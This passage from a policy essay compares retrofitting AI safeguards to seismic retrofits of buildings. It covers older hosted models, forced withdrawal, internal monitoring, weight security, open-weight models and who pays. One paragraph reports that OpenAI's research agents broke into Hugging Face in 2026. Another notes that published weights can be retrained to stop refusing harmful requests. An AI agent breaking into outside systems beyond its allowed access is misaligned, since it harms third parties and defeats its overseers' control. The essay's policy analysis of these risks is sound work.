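Developers face a similar decision when they invent a better safeguard or discover a new danger: whether to retrofit older models already in use. SB 53 requires risk reports only for new frontier models, so it exempts existing ones, much as a new seismic code exempts existing buildings.

Suppose a developer plans to offer an older model for one more year, and adding a new misuse filter would cost $5 million. Without the filter, there is a 1 percent chance that a criminal will use the model in an attack that costs the victims $2 billion and the developer $200 million in lawsuits and lost customers. The filter would prevent expected losses of $2 million for the developer and $22 million for everyone, including the developer. As with the apartment block, the investment is worthwhile for society but not for the party that pays for it.

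The developer has a cheaper option than the owner of the block. If it hosts the model on its own computers, it can retire the model and move customers to a newer one that already has the filter. It can also reuse much of the filter in later models, whereas a steel frame in one garage doesn't strengthen the next building. Some customers will object because they have tested their software with the old model and a replacement may behave differently, but this is a much smaller problem than rehousing 30 families.

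A company can withdraw a hosted model quickly. In June 2026, the US government used an export control order against Anthropic's two most advanced models, and Anthropic withdrew them. It restored them on 1 July, less than three weeks later. A city could not empty every building of a particular design in a day and reopen them all the same month.

Anthropic acted because the government ordered it to, so this doesn't show that a developer would withdraw a profitable model by choice. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue would lose about $520 million if it lost half its sales for 19 days. Withdrawal also hurts customers, and the harm will grow as hospitals, banks and governments come to depend on particular models. A regulator could then face the problem California has with its hospitals, where the strongest penalty would do so much harm that nobody expects the state to use it. Requiring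 developers to keep an older, safer model ready as a replacement would make the threat of forced withdrawal more believable.

### Internal systems and the security of weights

A developer can add safeguards to its internal systems without upsetting customers. But customers can't see those systems, so they won't pay a company more for running its research agents in a secure environment. Most of the benefit of these safeguards goes to outsiders such as Hugging Face.

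OpenAI paused some training and extended its monitoring in the summer of 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Building owners also often wait until something goes wrong. In Mexico, most retrofits follow earthquake damage, and Filippova and colleagues found few cases of owners retrofitting beforehand.

Unlike a steel frame, monitoring is also a daily expense for the company. A manager who wants to speed up research can reduce monitoring gradually, which an outsider would find much harder to notice than a missing column.

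Protecting model weights is more like strengthening a concrete tower. A developer may have to redesign its data centres, restrict which employees can reach the weights and slow down its own researchers. It has a selfish reason to do some of this, since a thief could give a competitor a model that was expensive to train. That reason is weaker when the likely thief is a hostile state mainly interested in weapons, because the public would bear most of the harm. Anthropic's decision to make protection against hostile states a recommendation for the whole industry is consistent with this weaker incentive.

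Better security also can't undo an earlier theft. If someone copied a model's weights last year, security improvements this year protect only newer models. A long deadline is therefore riskier for weights than for a building, which is no worse off after ten years without an earthquake.

Intermediate deadlines would help. In early 2024, long before the last retrofits were due, Los Angeles officials could see that 95 percent of owners of soft-storey buildings had submitted plans and 89 percent had permits. An AI developer could publish dates by which it will limit staff access, isolate its most important computers and let an outside team try to steal the model weights. Disclosing these steps would reveal little to a thief, and outsiders could see early if the company was falling behind.

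### Models with published weights

After a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot retrofit the copies other people have downloaded. The Chinese company Moonshot, for example, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot can add a filter to the version it hosts, but anyone with a copy can run it without the filter or retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. If Moonshot publishes a safer version, the old copies will still work.

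Developers therefore have to build in the safeguards for such a model before release, as builders have to place the ties in a column before pouring the concrete. The developer can leave the most dangerous material out of the training data. It can also retrain the model as an attacker would and measure what the retrained model can do. If that model is too dangerous, the only reliable safeguard left is to keep the weights private. Leaving out dangerous material has drawbacks, since knowledge of software flaws also helps people who defend computers, and a determined group may be able to train some of the missing material back in.

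Publishing weights lets researchers study the model closely and lets customers keep access even if a government orders the company to withdraw it. A developer can reasonably decide that these benefits outweigh the risks. But it has to decide using what it knows on the day of release, because it can't take the weights back if later discoveries about the model change its mind.

After a model is released, other people have to do the retrofitting, as if the neighbours of a weak building had to brace their own walls. Software companies fix the flaws the model could find, firms that host copies can add their own filters, and laboratories that make DNA to order can screen their customers more carefully.

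### Who should pay

The developer of a published model bears little of this later expense, so the developer has less reason to be careful before release. Making developers pay for some of the damage would help if a court could trace an attack to the model and the developer had the money. Neither is certain, particularly when the developer is in another country.

For hosted models, the developer pays first but can pass some of the cost on to customers through higher prices. Customers may also wait longer for answers or find that a filter blocks a harmless question. Security researchers who can't get help with legitimate work are affected more than most. Because much of the benefit goes to people who have never used the model, there is an argument for some public funding, especially for security against hostile states, which no company can provide alone.

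The largest AI developers have less excuse than a landlord with one building to say they can't afford a retrofit. A $5 million filter costs about two hours' revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year. A small developer, like a rural hospital, may be unable to pay. California's rule for hospitals, which gives extra time only to those that show they need it and commit to interim deadlines, could work for both large and small developers.
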